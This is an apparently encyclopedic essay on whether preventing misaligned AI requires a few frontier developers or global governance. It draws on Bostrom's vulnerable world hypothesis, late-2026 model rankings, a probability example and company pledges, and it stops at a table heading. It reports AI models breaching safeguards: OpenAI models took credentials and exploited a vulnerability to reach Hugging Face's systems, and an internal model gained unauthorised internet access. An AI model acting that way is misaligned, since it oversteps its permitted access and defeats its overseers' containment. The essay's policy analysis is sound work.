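# How Many Must Agree to Prevent Misaligned AI: A Few Frontier Developers or the Whole World

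## How many actors would have to agree

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. A misaligned AI pursues other aims. Such a system may be only a nuisance, but in the debate over international agreements the term means one capable enough for its unintended aims to lead to catastrophe. The debate centres on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached at the time, and on frontier developers, the companies or state projects able to train them.

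If only a handful of organisations can build a dangerous system, perhaps only they have to agree on how to prevent one. But their agreement would leave much of the danger in place if many others can build one, or soon will be able to. Nick Bostrom argued in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that some technologies may be survivable only under far stronger global governance than the world now has. Whether misaligned AI is one of them depends a good deal on how many actors could cause the catastrophe and how many of those an agreement would reach.

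An incident in July 2026 showed that the edges of the definition are not settled. OpenAI disclosed that several of its most capable models, running with reduced safeguards in what the company took for an isolated test environment, had obtained credentials, found an unknown software vulnerability and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a separate company. Much of the press wrote that the models had gone rogue. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) rejects that description. It argues that the models did what their instructions asked, which was to find complex paths through a computer system, and that the fault lay with the people who had switched off safeguards and failed to seal the environment. That account may well be right about blame, but it does not make the event much less worrying, since nobody at OpenAI wanted the intrusion. It also suggests that an agreement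 would have to cover how developers test and contain their models as well as when they sell them. In what follows, "deploying" a system includes running it inside the company that built it.

### Why a developer might go ahead anyway

A developer can know of the risk, wish to avoid it, and still deploy. Competition is the most familiar reason. Bostrom imagines that the scientists of the Manhattan Project had calculated a 1 per cent chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and that ten more years of study would have settled the matter. They would have wanted humanity to wait, but might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would not. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports a similar problem described by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in September 2026 that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's,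 because beyond that point Chinese projects would pull ahead. Developers may also disagree about the size of the risk. Where several judge for themselves, the one with the lowest estimate tends to deploy first, and the lowest of several estimates is more likely than the average to be too low. A developer may also have looked for a flaw and missed it. Before the American nuclear test Castle Bravo in 1954, Bostrom recalls, scientists calculated a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute.

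An agreement would have to address each of these reasons differently. A promise that rivals will also wait can relieve competitive pressure, but it doesn't help with a flaw that every party has overlooked unless they use the extra time to look for it.

### Two remedies

A small-group agreement includes only the few states or companies able to train frontier models. Its terms could range from shared safety tests to a joint halt in training. With few parties, it is quicker to negotiate, and each party has fewer others to check on. Its weakness is that it does not bind non-parties, the states or developers that have not joined.

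Bostrom uses "strong global governance" to mean the capacity to reliably solve the most serious problems of the global commons, and to secure cooperation between states wherever vital security interests are at stake, even where states have strong incentives to defect "or refuse to sign on in the first place". A treaty signed by every government would fall short if any of them could leave it in a crisis. Bostrom acknowledges that a global institution able to impose its will on any nation could fall into the hands of a pernicious ideology, with no rival left to show a better way. He does not claim that the benefits outweigh this danger, only that protection against certain technologies should be weighed against it.

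Arrangements in which a few states agree among themselves and then restrict everybody else fall between the two. They are easier to place if "how many must agree" is split into three counts: the actors who must consent, the actors the arrangement must constrain, and the actors somebody must watch.

A few actors can agree to a restriction that binds many others. In June 2026 the United States Department of Commerce required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Woodward and Rogoyski relate that Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign customers from American ones, so it switched both models off worldwide. Firms and public bodies in allied states lost access with no notice and no remedy under their contracts. One government had decided, one company had complied, and the users had no say. Bostrom goes further, remarking that his hypothesis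 would be satisfied if one superpower became dominant enough to impose a scheme on the rest of the world in an emergency. Whether such an arrangement would be legitimate, or would provoke the conflict it was meant to prevent, is a separate question.

The directive concerned the use of finished models, though, and stopping a foreign developer from training its own is harder. An agreement to do that would have to constrain every actor able to produce a dangerous system, including those who had refused to join. A small group can do this only while its members are the only capable actors or control something that outsiders need.

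The number of actors that must be monitored depends on where the bottleneck lies. In Bostrom's example from biology, a state could let a few closely monitored firms supply synthetic DNA as a service, and would then not have to monitor every laboratory that might otherwise own a synthesis machine. The nearest equivalent in AI is compute (the computation used to train or run models) and the chips that supply it. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the United States and China have about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems. Inspectors with access to large data centres in both countries would therefore see most of it, but they would miss the other tenth and any training run small enough to escape notice.

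### Who can train frontier models in December 2026

Public rankings give a first count. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models independently, publishes an Intelligence Index that combines nine evaluations of knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. On 27 October 2026 it rebuilt the Index as version 5, with 60 per cent of the weight on tests whose questions or answers are private, which developers cannot easily train on. Claude Opus 5.5 then led with 58, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol at 55.

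Releases in November overturned that order. The November release dates come from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup of the vendors' own announcements, and the new top score of 65 comes from PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The table lists the strongest recent model from each of nine developers.

| Developer | Country | Model | Released (2026) | Standing |
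|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 65 |
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | second on release; 58 to 65, inferred |
| Google | United States | Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November | 58 or more, inferred |
| Meta | United States | Muse Wonder Full | by 3 November | fifth or sixth of 15 models in each of six subjects |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | United States | Grok 4.7 | by 3 November | eighth to eleventh of the same 15 |
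| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | by 27 October | 46 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen4-Max | 16 November | ninth in a user vote on front-end coding |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | by 27 October | 32 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.3 | by 27 October | 32 |

Plain numbers in the last column are scores on version 5 of the Index. The ranges are inferred from the order of events. Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's previous model, took first place on 28 October, overtaking a leader at 58, and later lost it to Claude Fable 5.2 at 65. (TecAdmin dates Carbon's release to 10 November, so Artificial Analysis evidently tested it before release.) GPT-6.2 Astra then entered in second place, and Artificial Analysis (2026) called Gemini 4 Neon's gain over Carbon small. The subject rankings come from a comparison on Artificial Analysis's home page, which covers fields such as law, engineering and economics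 but omits the Gemini 4 models. The scores for DeepSeek and Z.ai come from a Chinese news report by 杨 (2026), *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*. Qwen4-Max's place comes from IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of the Arena platform, where users vote blind between models. Arena measures preference and is only a loose guide to capability.

The number of frontier developers depends on the cutoff. At 58 there are three, all American. Lowering the cutoff to 46 adds Moonshot and, judging by the subject scores, Meta. At 32 there are probably nine, in two countries. Below that the number rises quickly. The November ranking in HK01's *最新AI模型排名出爐 Gemini力壓GPT登頂 DeepSeek跌出三甲* also includes models from Tencent, ByteDance, MiniMax, StepFun, Xiaomi, iFlytek and Meituan. Artificial Analysis also tested a new large model from the French company Mistral at the end of October.

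The rankings also change quickly. On 4 September Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Google seventh among the laboratories, behind Moonshot and Z.ai, and less than eight weeks later Google was first. Some of that jump may reflect the new version of the Index. Even so, an agreement that chose its members from one day's ranking could leave out the next leader.

The table has a larger gap, since it shows only models that companies have chosen to release or submit for testing. It would omit a secret state project or a model that a company kept for its own use. No score on the Index marks the level at which a misaligned system could cause a catastrophe. If there is such a level, it stays fixed as the frontier advances, so developers now well behind the leaders may reach it a little later, depending on how fast capability spreads. Most states are still some way from reaching it if they have to train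 at the leaders' pace. Woodward and Rogoyski, who call the United States and China "producer states" and everyone else "dependent states", note that staying at the frontier costs 2 to 3.5 times as much every year as it did the year before.

### A worked example with invented numbers

A little arithmetic shows why the count matters so much. Suppose that n developers each have the same chance p, in any one year, of deploying a system that causes a catastrophe, and that what happens at one developer has no bearing on the others. One developer gets through one year safely with probability 1 − p. For all n of them to get through T years, this has to happen nT times in a row, and the probability of that is (1 − p)^(nT). The chance of at least one catastrophic deployment is the remainder:

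1 − (1 − p)^(nT)

The values of p, n and T below are invented, and nobody knows the true ones. If six developers each run a yearly chance of 1 per cent for ten years, the combined chance over those 60 developer-years is 1 − 0.99^60, or about 45 per cent. An agreement that cuts each developer's yearly chance to 0.1 per cent lowers the total to about 6 per cent. But if 40 outsiders gain the ability to train such systems halfway through, and each runs a 1 per cent yearly chance for the last five years, they add 200 developer-years at the higher rate and the total rises to about 87 per cent.

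| Invented scenario over ten years | Chance of at least one catastrophic deployment |
|---|---|
| Six developers, no agreement | 45% |
| All six agree | 6% |
| Five agree, one stays out | 14% |
| All six agree, 40 outsiders arrive after year five | 87% |
| No agreement, and the 40 arrive | 93% |
| The agreement also covers the 40 on arrival | 23% |

An outsider with a 1 per cent annual risk adds about as much danger in one year as a member at 0.1 per cent adds in ten. A single holdout among the six therefore more than doubles the total risk, and once the other 40 arrive, the agreement lowers the total only from 93 per cent to 87. Over the first five years alone, it lowers the risk from about 26 per cent to 3, so six signatures would be enough if something else could end the danger within that time. Even an agreement that covers all 46 leaves a 23 per cent risk, so for a large enough group,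 wide membership has to come with stricter safeguards.

The formula assumes that the developers fail independently, which is probably not true. Woodward and Rogoyski mention a leaked 2023 Google memo, according to which no laboratory had a "moat", or lasting advantage over the rest. If their methods are that similar, their mistakes may be too. In the extreme case, all six share every flaw and fail in the same year or not at all, so they count as one developer, and the ten-year risk without an agreement is about 10 per cent instead of 45. Uncertainty about p also lowers the risk, but by less. Suppose p is equally likely to be zero for everyone or 2 per cent for everyone. The average is still 1 per cent, but the ten-year risk for the six is about 35 per cent. An agreement can itself make the parties' errors correlated, for instance if they all rely on one safety test with a blind spot.

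Assuming independence also ignores how developers react to each other. In the example, the 1 per cent for outsiders stays fixed whatever the members do. David Sacks, a former Trump official, was objecting on the day of Amodei's essay that a slowdown lets adversaries with no such scruples catch up. An outsider who sees a chance to overtake may also take more risks than before. But if outsiders rely largely on the leaders' methods and published models, a slower frontier would delay them too. If the 40 outsiders arrived with two years left instead of five, the total in the example would be about 58 per cent.

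## Bostrom's argument for strong global governance

The worked example assumes that 40 outsiders turn up halfway through. Bostrom gives a more general reason to worry about what technology may make possible, and for whom. He compares human invention to drawing balls from a giant urn, with no way to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or a mixed blessing. A black ball would be a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes more to luck than to wise policy.

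Bostrom's main example is a history in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. A real bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are hard to produce. Bostrom imagines the physicist Leo Szilard discovering in the 1930s that a bomb could instead be made from a battery, a piece of glass and a metal object. Secrecy would only delay the spread of this knowledge, since other physicists would make the same discovery. If governments banned nuclear physics, the excluded researchers would wonder why, and some would guess correctly. After nuclear explosions had destroyed a few cities, governments might confiscate glass and batteries and put whole populations under surveillance, which Bostrom treats as the optimistic outcome.

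### The hypothesis

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain capabilities "that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless it "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall in global GDP of more than half lasting over a decade. He sets the threshold below extinction because he wants to know when the harm would be bad enough to justify drastic remedies.

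Bostrom calls the present world order the "semi-anarchic default condition" and gives it three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing even acts that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly oppose. There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly where vital security interests are at stake. People and states also act from a wide range of motives. Many pursue money, power or comfort, while a few, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if it badly harmed them.

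Bostrom treats the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. The hypothesis does not imply that civilization is doomed. How far the world would have to leave its default condition depends on the particular danger, so the hypothesis alone does not determine how many states must agree. A vulnerability can also end if someone finds an affordable protection against it. For misaligned AI, that might be a reliable alignment method cheap enough that every developer would use it, and an agreement would then have to last only until the method was ready.

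### Four types of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts the dangers by how they would come about. In a type 1 vulnerability, mass destruction becomes so easy that someone who cannot be deterred is almost bound to cause it, as in his thought experiment about an easily made nuclear bomb. He calls the people who cannot be deterred the "apocalyptic residual" and finds it plausible that they number more than one in a million, or more than 8,000 in a world of eight billion. The remedy is policing in every country that is good enough to catch each of them in time.

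In a type 2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors can devastate civilization and have incentives to do so. Bostrom's example is a nuclear stand-off in which whichever side strikes first escapes retaliation. He also includes gambles that nobody wants to take, as when imagined Manhattan Project scientists risk igniting the atmosphere for fear that Hitler would do the same. His remedy is global governance strong enough to hold states to an agreement that each could gain by breaking.

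In Type 2b, many actors each have a reason to do something slightly harmful, and the combined harm is devastating. Bostrom imagines a climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than the real one. This too calls for global governance, because some states would prefer to let others bear the cost of cutting emissions. It needs less surveillance of individuals, since emissions build up slowly and the world can tolerate a few polluters who evade the rules.

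Finally, a type 0 vulnerability is a hidden flaw that causes devastation by accident. For example, a physics experiment might convert ordinary matter into some other form and destroy the planet. The actors would have gone ahead even if they had coordinated perfectly, because they believed the benefits outweighed the risks. Bostrom argues that more caution by whoever acts first could help, but only if less careful actors don't then rush in with the same technology.

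### Which type misaligned AI resembles

In the 2019 paper, Bostrom says little about AI directly. He lists it among the technologies that might one day give states strong incentives to strike first. In a more relevant note on races to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, he writes that competition could make the leading developer choose between launching its AI before it is safe and losing its lead to someone willing to take greater risks. He classes this as a real-world version of type 2a.

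Only the first row of the table below is Bostrom's own classification. The others extend his types to AI.

| Type | How misaligned AI could fit | Whom an agreement would have to reach |
|---|---|---|
| 2a | A few developers race and launch systems before they are safe | Every developer in the race, and the states behind them |
| 0 | Developers all believe a system is aligned, and are wrong | Whoever builds it first, then everyone who can follow |
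| 2b | Many firms each hand a little more control to slightly misaligned systems | Most states, though a few lapses may be tolerable |
| 1 | Almost anyone can train or run a catastrophic system | Every state, and individuals within it |

Misaligned AI does not fit type 1 exactly. Bostrom defines that type by people who want destruction, but a careless or sincerely optimistic developer could also cause a misalignment catastrophe. The number of people who might set one off would therefore be larger than the apocalyptic residual, and widespread access would become dangerous sooner. However, careless people do not want a catastrophe, so warnings, licences and fines could influence many of them, though they would not deter someone bent on destruction.

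A technology could also change type. A race among three American companies and a few Chinese ones looks like type 2a. If thousands of groups could later buy equipment that ran the same capability, the problem would look much more like type 1.

### Four routes to safety

Bostrom considers four ways to stabilize the world, meaning to keep a vulnerability from leading to catastrophe. Humanity could restrict technological development, change people's motives, establish extremely effective preventive policing, or establish effective global governance. He expects only limited help from the first two.

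Halting technological development altogether would mean stopping inventive work nearly everywhere. Bostrom thinks this is unrealistic, and so harmful that it would itself be an existential catastrophe. He favours slowing particularly dangerous lines of work while speeding up protective ones, a policy he calls differential technological development. He notes that even a month's delay could matter if the danger is substantial in every month until defences are ready. But he doubts the policy would be enough against lasting dangers, where a defence is much harder to build than the threat.

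A halt to frontier AI training would fall under this narrower policy, so Bostrom's case against stopping all technology does not apply to it. But a halt would still have to bind rivals, and he thinks voluntary caution by one actor does little in a type 2a race. So restricting the technology would also depend on governance.

Changing people's motives does little against type 1 dangers, since a handful of willing people, or even one, may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Bostrom guesses that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. He reasons that nobody knows how many such people a new technology would require, and that the number could fall anywhere across several orders of magnitude with roughly equal probability. Halving the residual shifts it by about 0.3 orders of magnitude. If the uncertainty spans three orders of magnitude, the risk falls by about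 10 per cent, and if it spans six, by about 5 per cent.

Altruism would be little more effective against type 2b. Suppose an action saves each person some share of their annual income, and civilization collapses if half of humanity takes it. Bostrom suspects that a saving of less than 1 per cent would tempt that many. If people became twice as altruistic, so that it took 2 per cent instead of 1, the change would prevent collapse only if the saving were between those two figures.

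That leaves policing and governance. To show what extreme policing might involve, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag fitted with cameras and microphones. AI systems examine the recordings and pass suspicious ones to officers. He estimates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1 per cent of world GDP in total. But policing inside states cannot prevent a war between them, and he thinks stronger domestic control might make such conflict worse. It could also make arms agreements easier to verify, but he sees no reason to count on that.

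Effective global governance would let the world ban every state from using a dangerous technology destructively, with inspections as intrusive as necessary. Some type 1 dangers would require both policing and global governance. The paper's clearest case for including the whole world is one in which a single malicious person could start a pandemic that killed billions. Bostrom writes that it would then be unacceptable for even one state to lack the necessary controls, including one that refused them out of respect for its citizens' privacy.

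### Where fewer actors might be enough

Other passages allow for a smaller group. Bostrom observes that in some type 2a cases, only two superpowers or a handful of states with special capabilities might be able to cause devastation, so a shift in their attitudes could help a great deal. He suggests that a dangerous first-strike technology would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

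Bostrom is discussing dispositions there, and he still says that type 2a requires a robust ability to achieve global coordination. But a pact between two states would be enough while only they had the capability. It would have to be very reliable, because each state would still face the temptation to cheat that makes the situation dangerous.

At first, few people may also be able to use a new technology. Bostrom imagines a biological technique that initially requires specialised equipment and expertise. For several years, closer screening of staff in the relevant laboratories could lower the risk while the world prepared for wider access. He adds in a note that, where countries do not coordinate, people with bad intentions can look for the laxest rules. Screening in a few countries would give the world time to prepare only while the equipment stayed in those countries.

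Some technologies have a bottleneck that remains after their secrets get out. Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, quotes the American nuclear weapons designer Ted Taylor as saying that a crude bomb able to knock down the World Trade Center would need about a dozen kilograms of plutonium-oxide powder, some high explosives and a few things from a hardware store. The plutonium was the hard part to obtain. Chips are a weaker bottleneck for frontier AI, because better methods reduce the number needed for training, whereas the physics of plutonium has not changed.

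A superpower might be dominant enough to impose a scheme on everyone else, and Bostrom grants that this may be faster than negotiation. But he remarks that a state with such an advantage would already amount to a weak or latent form of global governance, so this case is not an exception to his argument.

Bostrom's practical advice is more modest than his general conclusion. He suggests that people trying to reduce these risks could reasonably start with partial measures in the fields where a black ball seems most likely, but warns that such measures protect against only some dangers, and perhaps only for a while.

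### Too little time

If a small group can act first, the world might put off stronger global governance until a danger is clear. Bostrom doubts that this would work. Throughout the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, and they could have lowered the risk by scrapping most of their weapons. Yet decades of effort brought only limited disarmament, even though Bostrom estimates that the world has spent well over 10 trillion dollars on nuclear arms. The danger may not have been great enough to force an agreement, but Bostrom calls the hope that a greater one would do so "rather shaky ground" on which to rest the future of civilization.

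Negotiation takes time. Somebody has to explain why an arrangement is necessary, answer objections, settle the terms and set up institutions. A few holdouts can delay the result for decades, and by the time one reluctant state is ready to join, another may have changed its mind. Meanwhile, there may be little time between when everyone can see the danger and when safeguards must be in place. Bostrom thinks safeguards could even be needed before everyone can see the danger, if the evidence leaves room for denial or if explaining the danger in public would spread dangerous knowledge.

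Some of these arguments favour starting with a small group if the warning is short, because holdouts and slow negotiations are worse problems with nearly 200 governments than with two. But two states held the great majority of nuclear warheads when arsenals peaked at 70,000 in 1986, and having only two main parties did not lead them to disarm. Bostrom also cites the slow response to climate change, and contrasts it with the Montreal Protocol, the treaty through which governments solved a global problem by acting against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

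### Is the world becoming more vulnerable?

The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a blog post named after the paper, doubts that small groups are gaining the power to do ever greater damage. He had seen no data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poisons, germs or computer hacking. He cites the writer Kevin Kelly's remark that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had plotted an index of how deadly weapons are. Per dollar, nuclear weapons were as deadly as an AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

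This is a fair challenge to type 1, but it has less force against type 2a, which requires only that a few powerful actors face bad incentives. If Hanson is right that great destruction will continue to require large teams, misaligned AI is more likely to stay in the hands of a few developers, and an agreement among them could last longer. But weapons are an uncertain guide to AI. A reader replied under Hanson's post that a thief doesn't pay to build or maintain a weapon. The same is true of someone who steals a trained model or downloads one with published parameters.

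Nielsen is less reassured by the past. He recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, relied on his expertise in explosives to dismiss the atomic bomb, but did not yet understand the new physics. Nielsen contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that, even under present governance, it is extremely unlikely that any set of capabilities will make the end of civilization nearly inevitable. He regards the two as ends of a continuum, and he does not think observation can settle the question in the usual way, because both concern technologies that nobody has yet invented.

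Hanson also worries that extreme cases make bad policy. For every unlikely catastrophe that more governance would prevent, someone may imagine another that it would cause. This objection applies more to general surveillance against unknown inventions than to rules for frontier AI, because developers are already building these systems and the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face gave governments at least one real failure to study.

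### Would faster progress be safer?

Maxwell Tabarrok (2022), in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, accepts for the sake of argument that dangerous inventions lie ahead but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that other inventions can serve as antidotes, and that faster technological progress overall shortens the dangerous interval before they arrive. Suppose a dangerous technology is due in 10 years and its antidote in 20. If everything moves twice as fast, they arrive in years 5 and 10, and the interval shrinks from ten years to five.

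The result depends on the antidote speeding up too. If only the dangerous technology moves twice as fast, it arrives in year 5 while the antidote still takes until year 20, and the interval grows to 15 years. For misaligned AI, the antidote would be a working alignment method, but alignment research may not keep pace with AI systems. Faster progress also leaves governments less time to negotiate.

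Tabarrok's objection about who obeys restrictions is stronger. He argues that if governments banned laser enrichment of uranium, companies such as GE and Hitachi would comply, while North Korea and Iran would be much less affected, so the ban would mostly stop peaceful uses. Similarly, the developers most willing to join an AI slowdown may already be the most careful. The objection is weaker where participants in the slowdown control the supply of advanced chips.

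Nielsen likes the idea of AI systems with very strong guarantees of safety, but thinks it works only if well-meaning people build the superintelligent ones. He suggests looking for "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic risks while giving equally strong guarantees of privacy and freedom. He reasons that surveillance is more naturally a monopoly than computation is. He leaves the question of how such a system would work to later research, and suspects that there are better solutions than Bostrom's.

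### The dangers of a world authority

Bostrom acknowledges that his paper says almost nothing about the drawbacks of stronger policing and governance, which he considers already well known. Hanson objects that anyone looking for new benefits of governance should also look for new drawbacks. Bostrom does briefly mention that better means of control could help despots survive rebellions, and that total surveillance could let an intolerant majority reach into every part of life. He adds that people who believed everything they said was on record might become guarded and conventional.

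Bostrom fears that a pernicious ideology could capture a global authority, but he also sees other problems with one. It would reduce useful competition between states. It might also seem less legitimate, grow sluggish and drift away from the public interest because it would be remote from the people it governed. Even a surveillance system that was built but left switched off would create what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government could switch it on. He suggests designs in which several independent parties must give permission before the system operates, and officials see only the information they need. A careful system built in calm times might also pre-empt a worse one built in a crisis. He leaves open whether anyone could achieve this in practice.

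Tabarrok thinks strong global governance might raise the total risk. A state with such powers would first have to keep them, and he expects that at least 15 per cent of the population would strongly resist it. Suppressing them could itself be a catastrophe. The state would also have reasons to discourage any technology that threatened its position and to develop weapons to protect it. It would need AI to watch everyone, which is a particular problem if its purpose is to prevent misaligned AI, because it might entrust policing to systems whose own aims are in doubt.

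Much of this applies to the Panopticon, which Bostrom offers as an answer to type 1. Inspectors who visited only large data centres could leave private citizens alone. Bostrom also argues only that the world would need institutions able to settle coordination problems where failure means devastation. These institutions would not need power over other matters.

A narrow authority could still use its power badly. When critics pointed out that people can often tell in advance which technologies look dangerous, Tabarrok conceded that they have some foreknowledge but answered that it does not make governments act well. Economists have known for centuries that farm subsidies are wasteful, he wrote, yet almost every country has them because they benefit a small, politically active group. Bostrom does not fully answer this objection, since he assumes that an effective global authority would use its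 power to prohibit the danger. The problem would remain in a pact between two governments, because each would face pressure from its own AI companies to interpret the terms generously.

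## The pledges of the leading AI companies in 2026

The narrowest form of small-group agreement is a set of promises among companies, without governments. In 2026 the heads of several American developers said they wanted something like this, and their companies took some steps towards it.

### From February to the White House accord

Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* explains that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires extra safeguards as the company's models reach certain levels of capability and risk. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor, the company would no longer pause when it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company far ahead of its rivals gives up little by waiting, so the new version removed the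 pledge in the situations where keeping it would have put Anthropic at a disadvantage.

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might push capabilities "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Their only request was to the US government, which they asked to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for a deliberate slowdown. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added in a personal comment that he would like the laboratories to start designing such mechanisms before the government got involved.

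In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei wrote that AI systems were speeding up the development of their successors, and that the July attack on Hugging Face had shown how a group of misaligned agents could behave. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of infected machines. In 2023 he had thought a slowdown made little sense, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about alignment. He now believed that even one or two extra years before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, provided that companies spent the time on alignment.

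His plan had three parts. Frontier companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that this would include offices, badges and company laptops. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators access.

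Anthropic's rivals responded within nine hours, according to Berkowitz. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that frontier development needed to be paced and promised to admit evaluators too. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was right but the details needed working through. Outlook India reports that Musk then qualified his support, saying that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about misalignment inside a company, where the Hugging Face intrusion began.

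In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to Business Standard.

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the text. Each company pledged to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, to have an internal team check that the controls work, to bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and to put a committee of its board in charge. The signatories also agreed to meet and set common standards, and acknowledged that it might later make sense to turn these steps into law.

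The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company chooses its own auditor and test methods because the accord provides for no common ones (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." None of the four undertakings limits how fast a company may train. Their merit is coverage, since the signatories include all five American developers in the earlier table of frontier models, but no Chinese developer signed.

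The companies went on releasing stronger models. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, which head the earlier table, all came out within ten weeks of Amodei's essay. Neon was Google's fourth Gemini 4 model since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan blog post. None of the three companies broke a promise by releasing these models. Amodei had written that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI said they meant to moderate the pace of this work. But outsiders could not tell whether the pace had fallen, because there was no agreed way to measure it.

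### The announcements of 30 November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and said Anthropic had instead moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a large body of data. Amodei said Anthropic wanted to protect the model's weights (its trained parameters) against theft and to improve the model's alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the delay. The company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

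Anthropic was also trying out a rule that, for 14 days after it finished training a model that advanced the frontier, it would not use that model for research on making later models more capable. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that Anthropic may use the model for safety and security research during that time, once it has confirmed that the model is safe to run internally. The company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety-related work and is moving more than 100 others. Smaller research projects continue, and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei admitted they will make up for part of the lost time.

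A few hours later Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how intelligent a superintelligence may become relative to people, which society could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. They also proposed that developers show sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, developers would have to show that people can still monitor what the model is doing.

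To measure capability, Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Lower perplexity means better prediction. OpenAI said that it would publish its progress on this measure despite the commercial sensitivity. But laboratories calculate perplexity in different ways, which makes the figures hard to compare. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded to critics that the methods differ, UA.News reports. Altman and Brockman did not mention a role for government or a penalty for companies that ignored the standards.

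| Company | What it did or undertook to do | What it only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Delay pretraining by at least six weeks; try a 14-day wait before using a new model for capability research; admit embedded evaluators | A legal wait of 60 to 90 days; mandatory tests and audits; legal powers to block unsafe models |
| OpenAI | Pause training and evaluation of its most capable models in September; admit embedded evaluators; publish perplexity results | Limits on superintelligence relative to people; shared capability thresholds |
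| All five American developers | Internal controls, an outside assessor and a board committee, under the White House accord | Turning these steps into law at some later date |

Nothing in the middle column carries a penalty, and the company concerned could reverse most of it overnight. Anthropic's 14-day trial lasts at most a quarter as long as the wait Amodei wants Congress to impose on everyone. The companies also seem to be giving evaluators less than they promised. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a detailed blog commentary by thezvi, credits them with letting evaluators in but argues that they have not provided full employee-like access, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. That is one commentator's judgement, but wanting to protect trade secrets is an ordinary motive and will not go away.

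### A payoff table for two companies

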